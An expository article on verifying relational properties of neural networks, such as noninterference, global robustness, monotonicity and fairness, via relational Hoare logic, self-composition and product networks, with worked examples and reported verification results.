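# Verifying relational properties of neural networks

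## Properties that compare several runs of a network

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in some set, including untested inputs. Most methods deal with one run at a time, where a run (or execution) is one evaluation of the network on one input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes a standard benchmark in which an aircraft controller must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A single run that gives this advice in that situation violates the requirement. Other requirements compare several runs, so no single run can violate them.

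Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a network whose inputs are income, debts and a flag for past illness, and promises that the flag will not affect the score. One applicant receives 640. That run cannot break the promise, whatever the number. But if the same income and debts with the flag reversed produce 610, the two runs together break it. The lender has promised noninterference, a requirement that computer scientists first formulated in the early 1980s for programs that handle secrets. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, writes it for a network N as a formula over two inputs that agree on their public part:

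∀ x, x′ : public(x) = public(x′) ⟹ N(x) = N(x′)

No condition on single runs can express this property. Suppose there were a list of permitted runs such that a network satisfies the property exactly when all its runs are on the list. A network that scores everyone 640 satisfies the property, so all its runs are on the list, and so are those of a network that scores everyone 610. A third network gives 640 to everyone without the flag and 610 to everyone with it. Each of its runs is also a run of one of the first two networks, so all its runs are on the list, but it violates the property.

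Exact equality is a strict requirement. Wurm points out that a network will fail it if the secret correlates with anything in the training data, though the outputs typically differ by too little to matter. Other properties allow the outputs to differ. Credit regulation, for instance, requires monotonicity, meaning that a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. The evidence of a violation is again a pair of runs, one with the lower value of the factor and one with the higher.

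### Hyperproperties and k-safety

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory of such requirements. It models a system as the set T of all its traces, where a trace is the sequence of states in one execution. A trace property P is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it when T ⊆ P, so each trace can be checked separately. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it when T ∈ H, so the traces must be checked together. Every trace property has an equivalent hyperproperty (the set of all subsets of P), but the lender's promise is a hyperproperty with no equivalent trace property. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) includes among hyperproperties the engineer's notion of robustness, the guarantee that disturbances will not push a system far from its expected course.

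The trace of a neural network is the list of its neuron values, layer by layer. In a deterministic network the input fixes the whole trace, so "for all traces" means "for all inputs", as *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) notes. A formula with two universally quantified inputs is therefore a statement about all pairs of executions.

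How many executions does it take to show a violation? A hyperproperty is k-safety if every system that violates it can produce some set of at most k finite executions, or beginnings of executions, that no compliant system could produce. Nothing the system does later, and no further execution, can repair the damage. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the range:

- For k = 1, a system may not write to the network after it has read from a file. A single trace with a read followed by a write refutes this, and 1-safety is ordinary safety.
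- For k = 2, two executions that look the same at the start to a user without clearance must go on looking the same to that user. This is observational determinism, and the evidence against it is a pair.
- For larger k, a system that stores a secret in k shares must never output all of them across its executions. If each execution reveals one share, it takes k executions to expose the secret.

Noninterference, monotonicity and fairness between applicants who differ in a sensitive attribute are all 2-safety properties of a network, meaning that two runs are enough to refute them. It takes k runs to refute a guarantee that no single perturbation (a universal adversarial perturbation) makes the network misclassify all of k given images.

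Some hyperproperties are not k-safety for any k. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all executions. However many slow executions an observer collects, enough fast ones elsewhere could still bring the mean under the limit. A cap on a classifier's error rate over a continuous range of inputs is similar, since no finite set of misclassified inputs can show that the rate is above the cap. Certain secrecy policies for nondeterministic systems are not k-safety either, because they require that for any two executions there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public behaviour of the other. An observer who has not seen the third execution cannot conclude that it is missing.

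The number k matters in practice because a k-safety property of one system is an ordinary safety property of k copies of that system joined together. This construction is called self-composition. Below, a relational property of a network is a hyperproperty over a stated number of executions.

### Local and global robustness

The property that verifiers of neural networks check most often is local robustness: a classifier must give every input near a chosen point x₀ the same class as x₀ itself. In symbols, with a radius ε,

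∀ x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⟹ class(N(x)) = class(N(x₀))

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any one coordinate. Although the formula mentions two inputs, only one of them varies. A single evaluation before the proof begins gives the class of x₀, which from then on is a constant. What remains has the form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(N(x))", with a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output, and Cordeiro and colleagues give this as the typical query that current verifiers solve. One run with the wrong class is a counterexample.

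Global robustness removes the fixed point. In the version that Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use, output j of a network is (ε, δ)-globally robust on a region Ω if

∀ x, x′ ∈ Ω : ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⟹ |Nⱼ(x) − Nⱼ(x′)| ≤ δ

Here ε limits the distance between the inputs and δ limits the distance between the outputs. The choice of letters varies between papers. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) and *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) both use δ for the inputs and ε for the outputs.

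When the input x₀ is fixed, running the network once is enough to recognise a counterexample, as Boetius and Leue explain. If the property instead quantifies over two inputs, x and x′, a counterexample must be a pair of inputs, because there is no correct output to compare a single run against. The condition on the outputs then relates two unknown values, so no set of acceptable single outputs can replace it. VNN-LIB, the language in which most tools accept queries, could not express such hyperproperties without special tooling when Cordeiro and colleagues reviewed it in January 2025.

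A global guarantee covers inputs that nobody has seen yet. Wang and colleagues give the example of showing that a vehicle will not collide within the next three seconds. Local proofs cannot show this because the inputs are not yet known, and in most systems it takes too long to run a new local proof for each input as it arrives.

However, replacing x₀ by a variable in the classification formula would not work. If Ω is connected and any two inputs within ε of each other must receive the same class, only constant classifiers pass, because a chain of short steps connects any two inputs and the class cannot change along it. One remedy is the tolerance δ on a numerical output, as in the definition above. The other is to exempt low-confidence predictions, as Athavale and colleagues do in their confidence-based version.

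### How a verifier bounds a single run

Tools for relational properties reuse the machinery for single runs, and a network small enough to calculate by hand is sufficient to show how that machinery works. A feed-forward ReLU network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums a = Wx + b and then usually applies the function ReLU(a) = max(0, a) to each sum. The following network is the running example in Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. It has two inputs x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and computes

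a₁ = x₁ + x₂, a₂ = x₁ − x₂, output = ReLU(a₁) + ReLU(a₂)

Let the requirement be that the output never exceeds 2.2 on this region.

Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from layer to layer. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight, and the lower bound uses the reverse. This gives a₁ ∈ [0, 2] and a₂ ∈ [−1, 1]. The first ReLU is stable because its input is never negative, so it passes a₁ on unchanged. The second is unstable because its input can have either sign, and its output lies in [0, 1]. Adding the two ranges puts the network's output in [0, 3], which is too wide to prove the requirement. The output cannot actually reach 3, because a₁ = 2 only at the input (1, 1) and a₂ = 1 only at (1, 0). Interval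 arithmetic ignores the fact that both sums depend on the same inputs, and the resulting range can be much too wide even without a ReLU. With the same weights and inputs between −1 and 1, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, calculate a range of [−4, 4] for the sum a₁ + a₂, which equals 2x₁ and therefore stays within [−2, 2].

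Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence on the inputs. It bounds each neuron by linear functions instead of by numbers, and for that it needs a linear substitute for the unstable ReLU. The usual substitute is the triangle relaxation. If z = ReLU(a) and a lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

These three lines enclose the smallest triangle that contains the bent graph of the ReLU. For the second neuron, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is z ≤ (a₂ + 1)/2. Substituting back to the inputs gives

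output ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5

and the right-hand side is largest at (1, 1), where it equals 2.5. That improves on 3 but still does not prove the requirement. The true output at (1, 1) is 2, and the surplus of 0.5 is the height of the triangle above the ReLU at a₂ = 0.

CROWN, a widely used method of this type, chooses a single lower line λa with λ between 0 and 1 for each unstable ReLU and works backwards from output to input, much as backpropagation does. Its successor α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient steps to tighten the bounds. A linear-programming solver can use all three sides of the triangle at once, but this takes more computation and is still not exact in general. Wang and colleagues analyze another network of this size that also has a ReLU on its output. For inputs within 0.1 of the origin, the linear program gives an upper bound of 0.144 on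 the output, whose true maximum is 0.125.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) closes the gap by describing the ReLU exactly. It adds a variable d that can only be 0 or 1 and imposes

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u·d, z ≤ a − l·(1 − d)

When d = 1, the constraints force z = a and a ≥ 0; when d = 0, they force z = 0 and a ≤ 0. Only unstable ReLUs need such a variable, one each, so good interval bounds speed up the exact method too. Letting d take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle again. In the example, the output is 2x₁ when d = 1 and x₁ + x₂ when d = 0. The maximum is 2 in both cases, and the requirement holds.

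Branch and bound reaches the same answer by alternating cheap bounds with case splits. Fukuda and colleagues describe the loop, which runs as follows on the example:

1. The verifier computes a bound for the whole problem. It obtains 2.5, above the limit of 2.2, and the input responsible is (1, 1). Running the network there gives 2, so the alarm is false.
2. It splits the problem at an unstable ReLU, here into the cases a₂ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≤ 0. In each case the ReLU is linear and needs no triangle.
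3. It bounds each case in turn and would split again if a case remained open. Both bounds are 2, so the proof is complete.

If the limit had been 1.9, the search would have ended at the first step, because the output of 2 at (1, 1) is a real violation. n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so much of the research on verifiers is about which neuron to split first and how to bound many cases at once. α,β-CROWN bounds thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, it won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024.

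A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every instance given enough time. Interval and linear bound propagation are sound but incomplete. In the example, they can only return "unknown" for the limit of 2.2. MILP is sound and complete for ReLU networks, and so is branch and bound if it can keep splitting until no unstable ReLU remains. These guarantees usually apply to a network that computes with real numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that the deployed program computes in floating point, so its outputs can differ from those of the verified network.

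All of these methods bound a single run, which can give a loose bound on the difference between two runs. Suppose two inputs to the example network differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. The exact output range of each run is [0, 2], which implies only that the two outputs differ by at most 2. The output is 2x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ elsewhere, so the outputs actually differ by at most 0.2, even when the inputs lie on opposite sides of the boundary x₁ = x₂. Since both ranges are already exact, the first bound is ten times larger only because it ignores the condition that the inputs are close together.

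## Proving noninterference for ordinary programs

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated noninterference in 1982 for computers shared by users with different security clearances. It requires that an uncleared user who enters the same inputs always see the same outputs, whatever the cleared users do. For a program that takes inputs, computes and stops, noninterference is the same condition on pairs of runs as the lender's promise, except that only the public outputs have to agree.

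The following program calculates a shop's bill z for n items at price p, where n is a non-negative integer, and updates the customer's balance s. The variables n, p and z are public, and s is secret.

```
z := 0
y := n
while y ≠ 0 do
    z := z + p
    if s > p then s := s − p else s := 0
    y := y − 1
```

The sign := stores the value on its right in the variable on its left, and y counts the items still to be billed. Three items at a price of 4 cost 12, whether the balance is 5 or 500. The two runs take different branches, though, because a balance of 5 covers only the first item. From then on, that run takes the else branch while the other keeps taking the then branch.

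If primes mark the variables of the second run, noninterference requires that z = z′ at the end whenever n = n′ and p = p′ at the start. This version compares only runs that terminate. If the program ran forever for customers in debt, an observer who never saw a bill would learn something about the balance, but the property would still hold. For many programs, though, the property is too strict. A login program has to respond differently to right and wrong passwords, so it cannot satisfy noninterference.

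### Relational Hoare logic

Hoare logic is the standard system for proving things about one program. Its judgement {P} C {Q} means that if condition P holds before C runs, and C terminates, then Q holds afterwards. Benton (2004), in *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations*, replaced these conditions on one state by relations between two states, which gives a judgement about two programs:

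C ~ C′ : P ⇒ Q

The judgement means that if the starting states of C and C′ satisfy the relation P, and both programs terminate, then their final states satisfy the relation Q. (Benton's version also requires that either both terminate or neither does.) It can express noninterference when C′ is a copy of C, and it can also express that a compiler's optimised code gives the same results as the original. *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic* (Naumann, 2020) traces many of the rules to a little-known 1983 paper by Nissim Francez.

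The rule for a pair of assignments is

x := e ~ x′ := e′ : Q[e/x, e′/x′] ⇒ Q

where the brackets mean Q with e written for x and e′ for x′. For the two assignments to the bill to end with z = z′, for example, z + p = z′ + p′ must hold beforehand.

Conditionals have a short rule for the case in which P guarantees that the tests e and e′ come out the same way. Two premises are then enough, one for each branch:

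C ~ C′ : P ∧ e ∧ e′ ⇒ Q  
D ~ D′ : P ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬e′ ⇒ Q

These imply that (if e then C else D) ~ (if e′ then C′ else D′) : P ⇒ Q. If the tests may disagree, the general rule also requires proofs for the two mixed pairs, C with D′ and D with C′. Loops whose tests always agree need a loop invariant, a relation that holds at the start and still holds after each joint pass through the two bodies.

For the shop program, let E be the relation p = p′ ∧ y = y′ ∧ z = z′. The proof has four steps:

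1. The runs start with n = n′ and p = p′. After the first two assignments, E holds.
2. E includes y = y′, so the two loop tests agree.
3. Each pass preserves E. Both runs add the same price to the same bill and subtract 1 from the same counter. The tests s > p and s′ > p′ may disagree, so the conditional needs the general rule, but all four pairs of branches change only the balances, which E does not mention.
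4. When the loops end, E still holds, and it includes z = z′.

Nowhere does the proof use the fact that the program multiplies n by p.

### Self-composition

Relational Hoare logic needs its own rules and its own tools. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, gave a way to use a verifier for single programs instead. Take a second copy C′ of the program, rename all its variables, and run one copy after the other:

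assume n = n′ and p = p′; run C; run C′; assert z = z′

This is an ordinary program with an ordinary assertion at the end. The copies have no variables in common, so neither can affect the other, and each terminating run of the joined program corresponds to exactly one pair of terminating runs of the original. The assertion therefore fails exactly when such a pair violates noninterference. The method is also complete in principle, because Hoare logic can prove every true assertion about a single program of this kind, including the joined program, provided that the necessary facts of arithmetic are available.

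Nagasamudram and Naumann point out in *Alignment Completeness for Relational Hoare Logics* that a relational logic with a rule for running the copies in sequence is complete even without its other rules, as Francez had already observed. Completeness in the usual sense therefore cannot show whether the other rules are any good, although they are the ones people find useful in practice.

The proof is hard to find because it has to describe everything the program computes in order to show that two results are equal. After C finishes and before C′ starts, the proof describes the first run only through an assertion R about its variables. If R allowed a bill of 13 for three items at a price of 4, the final assertion would not follow, because the second copy would compute 12. R must therefore imply that the bill is correct, z = n·p. To establish this, the first loop needs the invariant z = p·(n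 − y), and the second loop needs the same invariant for its own variables.

Tachio Terauchi and Alex Aiken identified this problem in 2005 and addressed it by combining self-composition with the older method of security types, which label variables as secret or public and track how information flows between them. Farzan and Vandikas (2019) report in *Reductions for Automated Hypersafety Verification* that, even for very simple programs, sequential self-composition often requires invariants far beyond what modern solvers can find. Automatic solvers are good at linear arithmetic, but the shop program's invariant contains p·(n − y), which multiplies two variables. If the price were fixed at 4, the invariant would be the linear equation z = 4n − 4y, which a solver would be much more likely to find.

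### Product programs

Since the copies do not share variables, a step of one and a step of the other can change places without affecting the result. The copies may thus run in any interleaving, and some interleavings have much simpler proofs. Gilles Barthe, Juan Manuel Crespo and César Kunz built on this freedom in 2011 with product programs. These can execute two copies together where they behave alike and separately where they do not, as Cheng and Farzan (2025), in *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification*, explain. One product for the shop program is

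```
z := 0; z′ := 0
y := n; y′ := n′
while y ≠ 0 do
    z := z + p; z′ := z′ + p′
    if s > p then s := s − p else s := 0
    if s′ > p′ then s′ := s′ − p′ else s′ := 0
    y := y − 1; y′ := y′ − 1
```

The loops have merged into one, while the conditionals on the secret balances remain separate. Because a single test now controls both copies, the verifier must also check that y and y′ always reach zero together. Otherwise the product could stop while the second copy still had items to bill, and a proof about the product would not cover that run. Here the relation E also guarantees this. E is the only invariant the loop needs, and it consists of three equalities between variables, so an ordinary verifier can prove the program with linear arithmetic alone.

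The choice of interleaving is called the alignment of the runs. Naumann describes it with a product automaton, a machine in which each step advances the first run, the second run, or both. A proof about the machine carries over to the programs only if the machine covers every pair of terminating runs. Two such machines are sequential self-composition and lockstep, which advances both runs together until one finishes, and there are infinitely many others.

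Lockstep works well for noninterference when public data control the loops, as in the shop program. Two runs with the same public inputs then go through the loop the same number of times, and their public variables are equal at every joint step. The proof needs only this equality, however complicated the loop's arithmetic is, provided the loop body computes public values only from public values.

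### Alignments other than lockstep

For other relational properties, lockstep can be as bad as running the copies in sequence. *Hyperproperty Verification as CHC Satisfiability* (Itzhaky, Shoham and Vizel, 2023) discusses a program that sums the squares of the whole numbers from a up to but not including b. A wider interval should give a larger sum. For example, the interval from 1 to 6 gives 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 55, and the interval from 3 to 5 gives 9 + 16 = 25. In lockstep, the sum for the wider interval is smaller at first (1 against 9, then 5 against 25) and overtakes the other only at the fourth step. An invariant would have to track the exact gap, which is itself a sum of squares. If the second run instead starts when the first reaches 3, the sums at that point are 5 and 0. Both runs then add the same squares until the second ends, so the first stays ahead.

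Farzan and Vandikas give an example with three runs of a program that multiplies by repeated addition, as the shop program does. The property is that (a + b)·c = a·c + b·c. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the running totals for the three products. If all three copies run in lockstep, the relation x₁ = x₂ + x₃ fails after one pass, when the left side is c and the right side is 2c. The relation holds after every pass if the first copy runs alongside the second for a passes and then alongside the third for b passes.

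In 2016, Marcelo Sousa and Işil Dillig introduced Cartesian Hoare logic, which extends relational Hoare logic to any fixed number k of runs. One application was to comparators, the functions that tell a sorting routine which of two items comes first. A comparator must be transitive, meaning that if a comes before b and b before c, then a must come before c. Demonstrating a violation takes three runs, one for each comparison.

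D'Osualdo, Farzan and Dreyer (2022), in *Proving Hypersafety Compositionally*, describe the usual proof method in this logic and its relatives, which is to rewrite the programs into equivalent ones until their structures match and then apply lockstep rules. The method fails on some small examples. Suppose a library function op always returns the same result for the same arguments, and op(a, b) = op(b, a). One program computes x = op(a, b) and returns op(x, x). Another computes x = op(a, b) and y = op(b, a) and returns op(x, y). The results are equal, but the first program calls op twice and the second calls it three times, so every alignment leaves one call unmatched. Cartesian Hoare logic also keeps k fixed throughout a proof, so a fact about two runs cannot be used in a proof about three. D'Osualdo and colleagues remove both restrictions with rules that split and recombine the set of runs.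 In the example, their rules can compare the first program's call op(a, b) with each of the second program's first two calls in turn.

### Searching for the alignment automatically

A good alignment makes the invariant simple, but one often can't tell whether an alignment is good until someone finds the invariant. Several groups have therefore built tools that search for both together.

Farzan and Vandikas use an automaton to represent a possibly infinite set of alignments. Their algorithm keeps a set of assertions as a candidate proof and checks whether it is sufficient for at least one alignment in the set. If it is not, the check produces a finite set of counterexamples that includes at least one from every alignment, and the algorithm uses them to extend the candidate.

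*Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) turns the search for an alignment into a game. In each round, the verifier chooses which copies take a step, and an opponent chooses among the states that could result. A winning strategy for the verifier gives an alignment and its invariant. In one example, two programs produce the same output, but one runs its inner loop twice as many times as the other. Linear invariants are enough if the alignment accounts for this difference, but not if the programs run one after the other or in lockstep. The paper's tool finds the proof within seconds. The game uses a simplified model of the programs that records only whether certain chosen conditions hold, so the result depends on which conditions are chosen.

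Itzhaky and colleagues wanted to use existing solvers for constrained Horn clauses, a restricted form of logical implication common in program verifiers. Each clause may have at most one unknown condition in its conclusion. Searching for an alignment appears to break this restriction, because in every state the tool must choose whether to advance the first run, the second run or both, and each choice is an unknown. They therefore define a state as "doomed" if every possible choice leads to a violation, which splits into a separate clause for each choice. The property holds if no permitted starting state is doomed. Their tool, HyHorn, was orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools. Most cases required no help from the user, and in the others the user supplied some of the conditions.

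Recursive programs, which call themselves, are harder. Two interleaved copies form an ordinary recursive program only if their calls and returns nest properly, and most interleavings violate this. Cheng and Farzan judged that an automatic search would take too much computation here, so they let the user assemble the alignment from a few building blocks. One block advances two copies together, each at a chosen speed. It suits a proof that doubling the number to be divided at least doubles the result of a whole-number division program, since the copy with the doubled number makes about two calls for each call of the other. Another block nests one copy's calls inside the other's. Alignments made from these blocks were enough for nearly all of their 103 test problems.

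### From programs to networks

A feed-forward network has no loops whose length depends on the input. Every run computes the same neurons in the same order, so two runs are in lockstep from the first layer to the last, and nobody has to search for an alignment. The only branching is in the ReLUs, each of which amounts to a short conditional:

if a > 0 then z := a else z := 0

The ReLU preserves the difference between two runs if both take the then branch, and removes it if both take the else branch. If the runs take different branches, the difference after the ReLU depends on the values as well as on how far apart they were. In the small network used earlier to illustrate bounds, the second neuron computes a₂ = x₁ − x₂. The inputs (0.5, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.5) give it the values 0.05 and −0.05, which the ReLU turns into 0.05 and 0, reducing the difference from 0.1 to 0.05. The inputs (0.5,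 0.41) and (0.45, 0.46) give 0.09 and −0.01, which also differ by 0.1, but the difference after the ReLU is 0.09.

In the shop program, the two runs could safely take different branches because both branches changed only the secret balance, but in a network the next layer reads the result of whichever branch is taken. The two inputs also usually differ from the start, so a proof can rarely use equality as an invariant and must instead track numerical bounds on the difference between the runs through each layer. When a ReLU is unstable in both runs, the general rule for conditionals requires bounds for four combinations of branches, compared with two in a proof about a single run.

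## Two copies of a network in one verification query

Self-composition carries over to networks almost unchanged. Since two runs of a feed-forward network are always in lockstep, two copies placed side by side form one larger feed-forward network, the product network (or twin network). For global robustness with input tolerance ε and output tolerance δ, the construction has three steps:

1. Duplicate the layers. The second copy has the same weights and biases as the first but its own variables, so each layer a = Wx + b gains a counterpart a′ = Wx′ + b.
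2. Constrain the inputs jointly. For every coordinate i, require −ε ≤ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ ε.
3. Compare the outputs. Add a last neuron D = N(x) − N(x′) and search for an input at which D > δ or D < −δ.

One input to the product network is a pair of inputs to the original, so an ordinary verifier can check the product network without special treatment of hyperproperties. If the verifier finds a violation, the two halves of the input are the pair that breaks global robustness. If it proves there is none, the property holds for all pairs. Verifying the lender's promise requires only a different second step, which gives both copies the same income and debts and sets the illness flag to 0 in one and 1 in the other. The output tolerance is then zero.

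### The two-copy query in Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) described this query and introduced the solver of the same name. The solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to ReLUs. It represents each ReLU by one variable for its input and one for its output, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and repairs them during the search. It splits the problem into cases only when the same ReLU has needed repair five times.

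Katz and colleagues ran their main tests on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Reluplex proved many single-run properties of these networks, but it could prove global robustness only for small networks. They attribute this to the second copy, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and to the inputs, which range over the whole domain instead of a small region around one point. Their single-run results suggest that the size of the input region matters a lot. For one test point, proving local robustness took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at a radius of 0.1.

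### Auxiliary networks for other properties

Many verifiers accept only queries in which the inputs range over a box, meaning that each input lies between two fixed numbers, and the condition on the output is linear. Boetius and Leue showed how to bring a wide range of global properties into this form by adding two small networks to the copies. An input network before the copies turns each point of the box into the tuple of inputs that the property compares. A satisfaction network after the copies takes these inputs and the copies' outputs, and computes a number that is non-negative exactly when the requirement holds. The verifier then has to prove that this number is non-negative everywhere in the box.

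Nobody trains the auxiliary networks. They are exact formulas, built from linear layers and ReLUs with the help of three identities:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b), |a| = max(a, −a)

For global robustness, the box contains an input x from the region Ω and a shift t whose coordinates lie between −ε and ε. The input network produces x and x + t, and uses max and min to move x + t back to the edge of Ω if it falls outside. The satisfaction network computes δ − maxⱼ |Nⱼ(x) − Nⱼ(x′)|. Other properties need different auxiliary networks:

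| Property | Inputs to compare | Number that must not be negative |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity: output j must not rise when input i rises | Two inputs, the second with the larger value of i | Nⱼ(x) − Nⱼ(x′) |
| Lipschitz continuity: the outputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs | Any two inputs | K‖x − x′‖∞ − ‖N(x) − N(x′)‖∞ |
| Dependency fairness: a sensitive attribute must not affect the class | One person's data with each possible value of the attribute | A number that is non-negative when some class has the top score in every copy |

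The satisfaction network needs the inputs as well as the outputs because some conditions, such as the Lipschitz condition, depend on both. For conditions on classes, Boetius and Leue write the requirement as a logical formula made of comparisons a ≥ b. They replace each comparison with the difference a − b, each "and" with a minimum and each "or" with a maximum, so the result is again a ReLU network.

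Their monotonicity example needs a correction because, as printed, it lets inputs other than i differ freely between the two runs. Any two runs with the same value of input i would then have to give the same output, so the output could not depend on the other inputs. The input network should give both copies the same values for all inputs except i.

When the sensitive attribute has A possible values, dependency fairness uses A copies of the network in one query. Because equality of classes is transitive, A − 1 two-copy queries that each compare the first value with one of the others would also be enough. Boetius and Leue themselves consider this notion of fairness too simple, because any network that never receives the attribute satisfies it.

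The paper proves that the composed network passes the ordinary check exactly when the original network has the global property. The proof only substitutes one definition into another. In practice, the verifier must support networks whose connections branch and rejoin, because the inputs also bypass the copies to reach the satisfaction network. α,β-CROWN already supported such networks in 2023. The paper leaves experiments to future work. According to the paper, specialised methods will probably remain necessary, but the construction can serve as a baseline for comparing them with general verifiers and as a way to check properties for which no specialised tool exists.

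### Robustness only for confident predictions

No useful classifier satisfies plain global robustness, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close and still have different labels. A counterexample near the boundary therefore does not show whether the classifier is unusually fragile.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, added a label ⊥ for inputs that the network does not assign to a class. Two inputs within ε of each other may then have different labels only if one of the labels is ⊥. A network that outputs ⊥ for every input satisfies this trivially, so training must also aim for accuracy.

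Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues kept the original labels and used the classifier's confidence instead. Most classifiers end with a softmax layer, which turns n scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

softmaxᵢ(z) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The class is the label with the highest probability, and the confidence is that probability. Their property has a threshold κ:

∀ x, x′ : x and x′ are close ∧ conf(N(x)) > κ ⟹ class(N(x)) = class(N(x′))

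For robustness, "close" means every coordinate differs by at most its own tolerance. For fairness, it means the sensitive attributes differ while all the others stay within their tolerances. The definition is asymmetric because only x has to be confident, so a confident prediction must not change class even if the new prediction is very uncertain. A later, symmetric definition permits such a change.

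A classifier is robust if every input within ε of a differently classified input has a confidence of at most κ. For example, a classifier with one input x and the two scores 2x and −2x has its decision boundary at x = 0. Its confidence exceeds 0.75 when the scores differ by more than ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which happens when x is more than about 0.275 from the boundary. With κ = 0.75, the classifier is robust for ε = 0.27. It is not robust for ε = 0.3, because the inputs 0.28 and −0.01 have different classes and the first has a confidence just above 0.75.

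### Encoding classes and softmax

Athavale and colleagues applied the product construction in Marabou, a later simplex-based verifier. They searched for two nearby inputs that the network classifies differently, the first with confidence above κ. Marabou accepts linear constraints, ReLUs, maxima and absolute values, but it had no operator for the index of the largest score and no "not equal" constraint. They therefore ran a separate query for each class i, in which score i is the largest in the first copy but not in the second.

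Softmax is harder to encode because it contains exponentials. The first step is to rewrite it with the sigmoid function Sig(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)):

softmaxᵢ(z) = Sig(zᵢ − log Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(zⱼ))

Let m be the largest of the other n − 1 scores. The logarithm lies between m and m + log(n − 1), which gives

Sig(zᵢ − m − log(n − 1)) ≤ softmaxᵢ(z) ≤ Sig(zᵢ − m)

The paper prints a plus sign before log(n − 1), but the derivation requires a minus. The second step replaces the sigmoid curve with straight segments that stay within a chosen error η of it. The implementation used 35 segments and η = 0.005. The verifier then estimates the confidence as the lower bound minus η.

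How far below the true confidence can this estimate be? If i is the top class, then α = exp(m − zᵢ) lies between 0 and 1. The upper bound equals 1/(1 + α) and the lower bound equals 1/(1 + (n − 1)α). The gap between them is widest at α = 1/√(n − 1), so the total error is at most

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2η

For two classes, the first term is zero and only the error of the segments remains. The first term rises to 0.17 for three classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. For three classes, the worst case occurs when the two bounds are 0.41 and 0.59, so the formula overestimates the error for highly confident predictions.

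To certify a threshold κ, the verifier runs the query with κ reduced by the error in the estimated confidence. If it finds no violation, the guarantee holds for the real network. If it finds one, the pair of inputs may be a false alarm, because the real confidence may be below κ. The soundness theorem also requires the estimated confidence to exceed 1/2, so with ten classes and an error of 0.5, the theorem cannot certify any threshold below 1. Athavale and colleagues therefore limit the method to networks with two to five outputs.

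### What Athavale and colleagues verified

The experiments used four small networks trained on public data about people. They predict credit risk (German Credit), income above $50,000 (Adult), reoffending (COMPAS) and bar exam success (Law School), with accuracies from 0.71 to 0.94. The paper says the networks have up to 50 neurons, while Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, most of whom also worked on that paper, later counted at most 15 ReLUs.

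The robustness tests varied the input tolerance from 0.001 to 1 and the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The Adult, Law School and COMPAS networks were robust at every threshold above 0.5, and each proof took at most 50 seconds. The German Credit network had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7. A 45-second binary search over the threshold showed that this network was robust from 0.75 upwards.

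The fairness results were more mixed:

| Network | Sensitive attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 s |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 min |

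The COMPAS network has three outputs, so the softmax error matters. When Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on a counterexample for ethnicity, the network's confidence was 0.969. They conclude that the network is unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, and that their method cannot decide in between. For gender, they found counterexamples at every confidence level.

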